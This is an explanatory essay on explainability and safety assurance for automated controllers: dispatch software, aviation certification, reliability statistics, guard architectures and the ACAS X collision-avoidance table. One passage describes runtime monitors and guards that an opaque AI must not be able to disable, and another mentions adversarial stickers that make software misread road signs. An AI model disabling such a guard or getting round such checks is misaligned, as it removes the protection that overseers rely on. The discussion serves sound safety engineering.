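# Explaining AI decisions in safety-critical domains: autonomous weapons, dispatch, trading and what assurance requires

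## What it means to explain and to assure an automated decision

Automated systems now help make decisions that can lead to deaths, from sending ambulances to keeping aircraft apart. A controller is a system that turns readings of a situation into actions or binding instructions, with or without a person between it and the outcome. Many controllers use machine learning. Instead of writing out the rules, engineers let a program adjust a large set of numbers, often millions, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained system may perform well even though nobody can give the reasons for a particular output. A controller is opaque when the person who needs those reasons cannot know them. Older automation without machine learning can also be opaque.

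Explainable AI is a research field that develops ways to recover the reasons for an automated decision. Safety assurance, an older branch of engineering, deals with the evidence that justifies relying on a system at all. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much explainability safety assurance requires, partly because they use "explanation" to mean several different things.

Suppose a woman phones the emergency number because her father has collapsed in the kitchen. Software rates the call as low priority, and the dispatcher accepts the rating and sends no ambulance. Afterwards the daughter wants to know why nobody came and whether she has grounds for complaint. The dispatcher needed a brief reason to accept or override the rating while she was still on the line. An engineer at the software company cares less about this call than about whether the software underrates a whole class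 of collapses. The regulator had to form a view of the software before it handled its first live call. If the father dies, an accident investigator has to work out what the software received, what it produced and what the dispatcher saw.

No single document would serve all five people. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a particular kind of person's understanding of a particular thing, in a context and for a goal. By that definition, a printout can be an explanation for the engineer but not for the daughter.

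McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, identified six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance with law or regulation, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Clarity is a precondition for the other five. The daughter wants to challenge a decision, so she needs an account of that one decision after the fact. The dispatcher wants confidence and control, so needs an account of one decision at the moment it matters. The regulator wants confidence and compliance, so needs an account of the whole model before approval. The engineer and the investigator need accounts of both individual decisions and the whole model. McDermid and colleagues drew the list from their own work with developers, industry and regulators and called for empirical studies to confirm it, so it is best treated as provisional.

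### Three sources of opacity

The daughter may get no reasons because the maker withholds them. The workings may be a trade secret, or the ambulance service may have bought access only to the outputs. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, call such a system a "closed box" in their technical specification on explainability, and reserve "opaque box" for a model that is not interpretable in itself. People commonly call both a "black box", but the difference matters in practice because a court order or a better contract can open a closed box.

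Lack of training is another source of opacity. Even if the maker discloses everything, and the software is two pages of statistical formulae that any biostatistician could follow, the dispatcher still cannot follow them. The remedy is to train the dispatcher or provide a screen that puts the formulae into the dispatcher's terms.

Neither disclosure nor training is enough to explain a large neural network's decisions. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies what it receives by learned numbers called weights. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that anyone with access can print every weight and intermediate value. The printout fully accounts for how the output arose, but no human can use it except for trivial problems. McDermid and colleagues add that the network may not have learned the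 features a person would use, so even a patient expert might recognise nothing inside it.

A single system can be secret, highly complex and run by poorly trained operators. Publishing its workings to those operators would remove only the secrecy.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is one that a person can follow. Examples include a small decision tree or a short list of rules, such as "if the patient is unresponsive and breathing abnormally, send an ambulance". The rules are the explanation of both each decision and the model as a whole. McDermid and colleagues regard such models as less powerful than many alternatives and treat the choice as a trade-off, while others hold that critical decisions should use only interpretable models.

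The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account that a second method produces for a model that is already built. The most popular kind is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. A toy example shows how it works. Suppose dispatch software scores calls from 0 to 100 on two signs, and an ambulance goes out at 45 or more. Here are two possible models:

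| Signs the caller reports | Combining model | Additive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Abnormal breathing only | 35 | 50 |
| Unresponsive only | 25 | 40 |
| Both | 85 | 85 |

Either model scores a call with both signs at 85 and a call with neither at 5, a difference of 80 points. The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, divides those 80 points between the signs by adding them one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. In the combining model, abnormal breathing adds 30 points when it comes first (from 5 to 35) and 60 when it comes second (from 25 to 85), an average of 45. Unresponsiveness adds 20 points when it comes first and 50 when it comes second, an average of 35.

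In the additive model, abnormal breathing adds 45 points in either order and unresponsiveness adds 35, so the two models' attributions are identical. But if a patient is breathing abnormally and is still responsive, the additive model sends an ambulance and the combining model does not. An engineer who had only the attribution could not tell which model was running or what it would do with the next call.

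Real models have many more inputs, and the exact calculation soon becomes too large to run. Twenty yes-or-no signs already give over a million combinations to score. Practical tools therefore estimate. SHAP approximates Shapley values. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs for one decision, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to the results, assuming that it behaves like the complex model for similar inputs.

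A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the call with both signs, "had the patient been responsive, no ambulance would have gone" is true of the combining model (35 points) and false of the additive one (50). This counterfactual distinguishes the two models, which the attribution could not do, but it describes only one change to the input of one decision.

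Attributions can still be useful. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks trained on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method called DeepLIFT assigned ethnicity, gender and age almost no importance in the first network, but gave age and gender noticeably more in the second. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since hiding such characteristics from a model rarely removes bias. But a regulator comparing the networks could see from the attributions, and not from the accuracy figures, that it should ask about age and gender.

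All of this assumes that the attribution describes the network correctly. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, but an unfaithful one can still be plausible and fit the decision. Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision and only one matches the process behind it. They call an explanation drawn from the decision process itself "introspective" and one assembled from outside a "post-hoc rationalisation", with a continuum between them. They note that the person receiving an explanation may have no way to tell which kind it is. They think a plausible story is enough when a service robot is asked why it took the long way round, but they want an introspective explanation for accident investigation or legal compliance.

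Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, but this text may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though both come from the same network. Sheh and Monteath observe that when networks are trained to produce explanations alongside decisions, nothing guarantees that the explanation came from the same operation as the decision. The same caution seems to apply to written reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out how often such accounts are accurate.

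Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a decision leaves out why the system was designed as it was. It could show that abnormal breathing was worth 45 points on a given call, but not why the ambulance service set the threshold at 45 instead of 30. A threshold of 30 would have sent more crews to people who did not need them and missed fewer people who did. McDermid and colleagues call the reasons for such choices normative and say that explanation methods cannot supply them. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the threshold and the training data.

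### Explaining, predicting, checking and recording

The daughter needs a local explanation, which covers one decision, but the regulator is asking about the whole system and needs a global explanation. As the two dispatch models show, many local explanations do not add up to a global one. Sheh and Monteath also distinguish between explaining how a model used its input and explaining how it came to be that way. If an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a map of the pixels that influenced the decision helps somewhat, but an account of what in the training data led to the mistake may also suggest where the system will make it again.

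Explaining a past decision is also a different task from predicting future ones. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward notes that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict what the model will do. Prediction does not always require knowing why the model behaves as it does. If software has missed 2 cardiac arrests in every 100 over many thousands of varied calls, a manager can forecast next month's misses fairly well, provided next month's calls resemble the old ones.

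Sometimes a person can check an output without knowing the reasons for it. The dispatcher, for example, can ask the daughter to hold the phone near her father's mouth, then listen. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies this logic to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if people rely on those outputs unchecked. Checking only helps if there is time for it, so a two-minute check is no use for a decision that must be made in ten seconds.

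Finally, recording preserves what happened. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA treats data recording as a separate capability from explainability, with its own uses in safety monitoring and accident investigation. An investigator can use a log to confirm that the software gave the father's call a score of 25. The investigator still has to find out why, but without the log would have no record of the score to explain.

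### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation, rail and nuclear power industries usually set out the justification in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact or result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

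For the ambulance software, the claim might be that dispatchers in this city who use it miss no more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who do not. The evidence might be 10,000 recorded calls matched to hospital diagnoses, with fewer misses when dispatchers had the software. The argument would be that the recorded calls are typical, so the result should hold for future calls. A critic would probably challenge the argument. The recordings may contain few callers who speak the local language badly, or dispatchers may grow less attentive once they are used to the software.

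This safety case contains no explanations of individual outputs. Explanations can be used in it as evidence, for instance to show that the model responds to breathing and not to background noise, but they do not make a system safe. A three-line rule that sends no ambulance to anyone over 80 is interpretable but unsafe.

Lee and colleagues point out that engineers could support the safety case for a conventional system by designing it to a precise specification, searching systematically for hazards, and showing part by part that it behaved as specified. That is firmer than the argument often made for AI systems, which is only that they are no worse than the existing system. In this example, the existing system is a room of human dispatchers, and nobody ever certified it.

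### From requirement to code, and where a trained network breaks the trace

Aviation has the most developed version of the conventional method. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers refine system requirements into software requirements, then detailed design, then code, and verify the result with tests. They record the links in both directions. If the ambulance software had followed this method, one requirement might read "an unresponsive patient with abnormal breathing shall receive top priority". A reviewer could trace it to the few lines of code that compare the two fields and to the tests that exercise them. The reviewer could also trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and so find code that performs a function nobody asked for.

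Engineers also check for gaps by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Code that never runs during testing points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a stray function.

A trained network can still have high-level requirements, such as a minimum share of cardiac arrests detected, but they can't be traced to its individual weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that the intended behaviour emerges from training data rather than written "shall" statements, and that nobody can interpret an individual weight. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises every unit in the network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

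The break is the loss of a written statement of the intent behind each step, against which a reviewer could judge whether the output is right. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network fails the standard's assumption that the same input always produces the same output, but this looks wrong for the kind of network in question. Once engineers have frozen the weights after training, the network ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise call the outputs neither random nor unpredictable.

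EASA's proposed substitute, "learning assurance", moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Applicants document where the data came from, show that the data represent the conditions the system will meet, record which training run produced each version of the model, and put numerical bounds on how well performance will carry over to unseen inputs. This restores some traceability, since an auditor can establish how a given network was produced, though still not what any part of it is for.

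Regulators have so far accepted the substitute only for software whose failure would do less severe harm. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A the most severe. EASA said in 2024 that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration started lower, at level D, with a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, including software that reads runway signs. A dedicated standard, ED-324, is still a draft, which EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group responsible for it, lists as due on 31 December 2026. EASA also concedes that applicants may not always be able to open the black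 box, and expects them to take further measures against the remaining risk when they can't.

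## Why an unexplainable controller is said to need special justification

EASA's call for further measures when nobody can open the black box rests on an argument that safety engineers were making well before the current generation of AI. Special justification is the extra evidence that a developer owes because nobody can explain a system's decisions. The case for demanding it runs as follows:

1. A claim that a controller is safe covers every situation it may meet in use, including situations that nobody tested.
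2. Where a failure could kill many people, the acceptable failure rate is so low that testing alone cannot establish it.
3. Engineers normally fill the gap by inspecting the design. They work out why the system behaves as it does and reason from that to the untested situations.
4. Nobody can inspect an opaque controller in this way.
5. Anyone who wants to use one therefore owes some other evidence about the untested situations.

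Under this argument, the developer of an opaque controller must provide more evidence than the developer of an explainable one, even if the two controllers fail equally often, because nobody knows either failure rate before the controllers enter service.

Nusser (2009), in *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Magdeburg, applied this reasoning to car airbags. A program that decides when to fire an airbag has to be right in crashes unlike any in its training data. Nusser objected that a neural network's high accuracy on the available data proves nothing about how it handles other combinations of inputs. Nusser proposed combining many small models, each of which uses only two or three inputs, so that an engineer can plot each model and see what it would do in regions without data. Nusser concluded that experts could then guarantee that the result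 is correct. That seems too strong, since an expert can overlook a bad region on a plot, but the method does let experts inspect how the models handle untested situations.

Luke Muehlhauser turned the argument into advice about research in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He quoted Nusser at length and suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. He presented this as one common view and listed doubts about it. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it is unclear whether that still holds at 100,000 of each. Some of a system's transparency may also come from the interface people use to inspect it. If these doubts are right, premise 4 is a matter of degree,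 and a very large conventional program may be closer in transparency to a neural network than the argument implies.

### What testing alone can establish

Suppose a controller runs for T hours without failing. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean run would have to be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

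e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of at most about three failures per thousand hours. For the most serious failures, the limit in civil aviation is about one per billion hours. Setting 3/T equal to one in a billion gives T = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel cuts that to 340 years. If a single failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, and the test must run more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

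The same reasoning works for separate demands, such as emergency calls. If software mishandles a fraction p of calls, the probability that it handles n calls without a mistake is (1−p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that probability falls to 5% at about 3,000 calls, and an ambulance service could replay that many recordings. But a claim about one kind of call has to be tested on calls of that kind. To show that the software misses no more than one cardiac arrest in a thousand, the service needs recordings of 3,000 cardiac arrests, which means 300,000 calls if one call in 100 is an arrest.

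Two papers from the early 1990s made this limit well known. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for T hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester would wait over a million years to see a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

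Littlewood and Strigini explain why the aviation target of one failure per billion hours is so strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

The limit is much less severe for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated test times for systems with different input rates, assuming that a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. Reaching the aviation target would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, as in flight control, but 1.32 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They thought such fast testing unrealistic for most real-time systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made very long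 simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Premise 2 therefore holds for a controller that acts many times a second under an aviation-grade target, but not for many less demanding systems, where a few thousand realistic trials may be enough.

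### When the calculation breaks down

The 3/T bound requires a constant failure rate, a tester who recognises every failure, and a system that stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so a failure-free run before the repair is weak evidence about the system after it. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights at once, so testers presumably have to start counting failure-free time again.

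The requirement most easily broken is that the test inputs resemble those in real use. Suppose an image classifier gets one picture in a million wrong. Testing it on three million pictures without an error would support that figure, but an adversary who finds one picture it gets wrong can make it fail every time by showing it that picture. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) mention a real example in *Assurance of AI Systems*, where small images stuck on traffic signs can cause software to misread the signs.

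The inputs can shift without an adversary. Suppose a trading program has been tested on years of mostly calm prices, with violent swings in one minute out of every thousand. The program could mishandle all of those minutes and still have a failure rate of only 0.1%. In a crisis, half the minutes in a day might be that volatile. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that in a setting as complex as driving nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs, so any failure rate measured there is an approximation, however many miles the car has driven.

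### How far inspection fills the gap

Inspection gives engineers a reason for confidence before the first test. Suppose an assessor has studied a program's design and is 95% sure that it contains no dangerous faults. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, so the assessor can already be at least 95% sure that it will run safely for any period, however long. Testing only has to address the remaining 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, given this initial confidence, n hours without a dangerous failure make another 10n likely. If the first aircraft of a new type will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing can support that year, and a failure-free first year then supports the next. The argument rests mostly on the initial 95%, which comes from understanding the system, so a developer who cannot understand a neural network has no such figure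 to start from.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that inspection justifies so much confidence even in conventional software. If a development method has succeeded on all eight of its previous projects, a standard formula, (n+1)/(n+2), gives a 90% chance of success on the ninth. Even that figure assumes the ninth project resembles the others. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No feasible test would find those faults, so reviewers would have to. Looking back in 2011, they said roughly that aviation rules require a tiny probability of software failure, that nobody can demonstrate it, and that the authorities therefore accept a different and insufficient method. They admitted that some people called this a caricature. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini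 still complained that expensive analyses of very rare accidents "are so often wrong".

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that airliners are certified this way and that their safety record vindicates the method. That record deserves weight, although the industry changes its designs slowly and so can reuse evidence from earlier aircraft. Premise 3 is probably best read as "inspection fills much of the gap, in industries with long experience". On that reading, the developer of an opaque controller must still provide extra evidence, but the developer of a conventional one also has more to justify.

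### Rudin's stronger claim

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) would often rule out opaque controllers altogether. She considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report the accuracy of the best interpretable methods on the same task.

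The proposal depends on such models existing. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The long questionnaire also invites errors, since if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those improved accuracy by more than any change of algorithm.

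Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. This argument works against a second model that imitates the first on every input, but it seems less convincing against a narrow statement. In the dispatch example, "Had the patient been responsive, no ambulance would have gone" was exactly true of the combining model, yet that statement alone could not replace the model. Narrow explanations can also be uninformative. Rudin shows a picture of a husky for which the map of pixels that influence the network's score for "husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "flute".

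The claim is strongest for tabular data, such as ages and prior offences. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that some kinds of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. Rudin had not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but drew that experience from criminal justice, healthcare, energy reliability and financial risk, which are easier tests of the claim than a car that has to recognise a cyclist at dusk.

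### Objections and replies

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, objects that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs worked, and London thinks careful validation should likewise be enough for diagnostic software.

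One reply is that drug trials have the limits of any statistical test. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of it, the trial supports a death rate of at most one in a thousand. That limit may be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious illness, but it is far too weak for flight control. Drugs also come with dose limits, lists of patients who must not take them, and monitoring after approval. London's examples therefore fit the argument's conclusion quite well, since regulators did demand other evidence, but they count against the claim that this evidence must be an explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability on different grounds. They argue that a diagnosis only helps if doctors and patients make good use of it, and that doctors and patients may do better with a slightly less accurate system that they can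 understand.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, see a double standard in demanding a full account of a machine's mechanism while accepting the reasons people give for their own decisions. Judges and doctors cannot inspect the workings of their own brains, and the reasons they give may be tidied up afterwards. But people don't rely on a doctor's stated reasons alone. Doctors also pass exams, work under supervision and build up a record, which provides the kind of evidence premise 5 requires. In addition, a thousand copies of one program will all make the same mistake on a confusing call, whereas a thousand human dispatchers will make different ones. The objection does succeed against anyone who holds a machine to a one-in-a-billion target for a job that people now do much less reliably.

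Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its consequences, whatever kind of algorithm made it. Denying someone a loan calls for reasons, but many other outputs do not, even when the system is opaque. The "catch" is that if people already know which considerations may count towards a decision, they could write those down as rules and do without machine learning.

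This is a good account of what the daughter in the dispatch example is owed, but it fits a regulator's problem less well. A power-grid controller may make thousands of small adjustments a day that nobody would ask about, and the regulator still needs reason to expect the next million to be safe. The catch also seems too hastily argued. People may know that age and past offences are acceptable considerations without knowing how to combine them, and Rudin's three rules came from a learning algorithm.

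Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say a system needs no explanation when its mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting mail by postcode and aircraft collision avoidance, where regulators accepted an opaque decision table. They think explanations matter most when nobody can write down everything they want from a system, because then no test can check for all of it. A defender of the argument can accept most of this, because thorough validation is a special justification. The open question for any new controller is whether it has been validated enough, and the exemption can lapse if conditions change.

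### What can serve as special justification

Developers can offer five main kinds of substitute evidence, and most serious proposals combine several:

- Statistical testing works when the target is modest and the inputs are stable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for the most critical software while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.
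- Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a system meets a written specification for every input, so it speaks directly to untested situations. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, judge it impractical for large neural networks. It also applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and either description can be wrong.
- Restricted conditions shrink the set of untested situations. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception on a shared road and far less on its own track. Someone or something has to notice when the conditions no longer hold.
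- Monitoring in service means comparing what happens with what the developer predicted. When a network reports objects with 80% confidence, for instance, about 80% of them should be real, and a fall to 60% is a warning. Monitoring suits frequent, minor failures. For a rare catastrophe, the warning may be the accident.
- A guard is a simpler, separately verified component that limits what the opaque controller may do. Hard limits on the orders a trading program can place are one example.

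### How a guard works

A delivery drone might have to stay inside a fixed block of airspace while a neural network flies it at up to 20 metres per second, choosing routes nobody can explain. A separate unit reads the drone's position and can take over and brake. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to stop from top speed. Half a second's delay in taking over adds 10 metres, and error in the position reading adds another 5. If the unit always takes over 65 metres from the boundary, the drone stays inside. This calculation doesn't depend on how the neural network chooses its route, so an engineer could replace or retrain the network without redoing the calculation, provided the top speed stayed the same.

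Winther and Fredriksen say that a developer using this kind of design has to show that the monitor detects trouble and hands over control early enough, that the backup can keep the system safe from the moment it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the backup. In the drone's case, the last requirement rules out letting the neural network write to the memory the backup uses. The task is easier where a plant already has an independent safety system, as nuclear reactors do. A badly behaved AI then causes unnecessary shutdowns, which are expensive but safe.

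Multiplying the failure rates of a controller and its guard usually overstates the guard's benefit, because some situations are hard for any system. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each component independently fails in a tenth of those and in none of the rest. Each then fails in one situation in a thousand, so multiplying the rates predicts that they fail together in one in a million. They actually fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

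Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to multiply legitimately, and Bloomfield and Rushby draw on it. It requires a guard so simple that it may contain no faults at all, which they call "possibly perfect". The pair can fail only if the controller fails and the guard has a fault, so:

P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(guard has a fault)

An assessor can multiply the probability that the controller fails by the probability that the guard has a fault, because any fault in the guard is there before a situation arises, and a hard situation cannot make one more likely. If the controller fails in one situation in a thousand and the assessor puts the chance of a fault in the guard at 1%, the chance that both fail in a given situation is at most one in 100,000. If an adversary can make the controller fail at will, the first probability rises to 1 and the bound becomes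 1%.

The core of Rushby's case for relying on guards is that very high confidence requires near-complete understanding of the critical parts, so engineers should arrange for those parts to be ones they can understand. The 1% remains a judgement, however. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and an assessor would need such figures to defend the number. Even a perfect guard also protects only against the dangers its designers thought of.

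The design is harder to apply when the guard has to recognise objects. A drone can find its position with conventional instruments, but a guard for a self-driving car needs to know where the pedestrians are. If it gets that information from the car's own neural networks, it will approve a path through anyone they missed. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned movements against that software's output would have had the same problem.

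Winther and Fredriksen think radar or laser ranging with simple rules can handle collision avoidance without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which emergency braking would not address, and note that a guard that brakes too often is a nuisance and possibly a danger. Their compromise borrows from nuclear power, where a limiting system intervenes before an emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception would monitor the first and correct it gently. Nobody would have to trust either AI system fully, because a simple, verified braking system would back up both, acting rarely enough for passengers to tolerate it.

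## Aircraft collision avoidance: an opaque decision table that was accepted

For aircraft collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim use as an example, aviation accepted a controller that nobody can explain decision by decision. If two aircraft come too close and air traffic control has not separated them, a computer on board tells the pilots how to avoid a collision. Regulators worldwide require large commercial aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Engineers wrote its logic by hand, as rules and thresholds such as the number of seconds before closest approach at which to raise an alert. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, TCAS often raises false alarms, which add to pilots' workload.

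Its successor, ACAS X, uses advice calculated by a computer instead of hand-written rules about when to climb or turn. Engineers describe how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and the computer finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also call for turns. The standards bodies EUROCAE and RTCA published performance standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020.

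### From costs to a table

The engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly in response to the controller's actions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each action and outcome. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the aircraft got there.

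For horizontal manoeuvres, ACAS Xu describes a state with seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means carry on, and the other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

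The expected cost C of taking action a in state s is the immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best available action at every later step:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in that state. Dynamic programming solves this by starting at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and working backwards.

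In a toy version, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an order to turn carries a penalty of 50. One second before the closest approach, the intruder is either near the drone's path or off to one side. If it is near, the chance of a collision is 2% without a turn and 0.1% with one. If it is off to one side, the chances are 0.3% and 0.1%. Two seconds before the closest approach, the drone can either turn early or wait. If it waits, the intruder is equally likely to end up near or off to one side. If it turns early, the chance that the intruder ends up near falls to 10%.

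| State | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of turning | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last second, intruder near | 200 | 60 | Turn |
| Last second, intruder to one side | 30 | 60 | Carry on |
| One second earlier | 45 | 83 | Carry on |

The 45 in the bottom row is the average of 60 and 30, the lowest penalties in the two rows above it. The drone waits because it usually won't need to turn later. If the engineers cut the penalty for a turn from 50 points to 5, turning also has the lower penalty when the intruder is off to one side (15 points against 30). The drone then has fewer collisions but makes more needless turns. The penalties therefore serve the same purpose as the hand-written thresholds in TCAS, and someone still has to choose them.

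The real problem is harder because sensors are imprecise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the ACAS X model as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller has to act without knowing the exact state. The table is also very large. The version used in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) has 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 times, which combine into almost 90 million states. Each state has five expected costs, and there is a separate table for each of the five previous advisories, so the tables hold over two billion numbers.

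An engineer who wants to know why the drone should turn left in one of those states will find five numbers, the smallest of which is for "weak left". Saying that this action has the lowest expected cost is a faithful explanation, but it also applies to the recommended action in every other state. The specific reason is buried in an average over a vast number of possible continuations, each with its own later decisions. The engineer can see the costs and the flight model, and can rerun the calculation with different ones. ACAS X therefore has a good global explanation but almost no usable local ones.

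### What the evidence for acceptance can show

Certification relied heavily on simulation. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification methods included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, that many encounters without a failure would support a failure rate of at most two per million. For a system that acts rarely, such a test can support a much lower failure rate per flight hour. If an aircraft meets a serious encounter once in 10,000 flight hours, two failures per million encounters would mean one failure in five billion hours, which is within aviation's strictest limit.

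No collision avoidance system can resolve every encounter, since an intruder may turn towards the aircraft at the last moment. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS on the same simulated encounters is therefore more informative than looking for a perfect record. The comparison has to count both collisions and alerts, because a system could reduce collisions by ordering a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft appeared, but pilots would soon stop trusting it. The designers of ACAS X aimed to make collisions less likely than with TCAS while keeping unnecessary alerts to a minimum, and the penalties in the model represent that trade-off directly.

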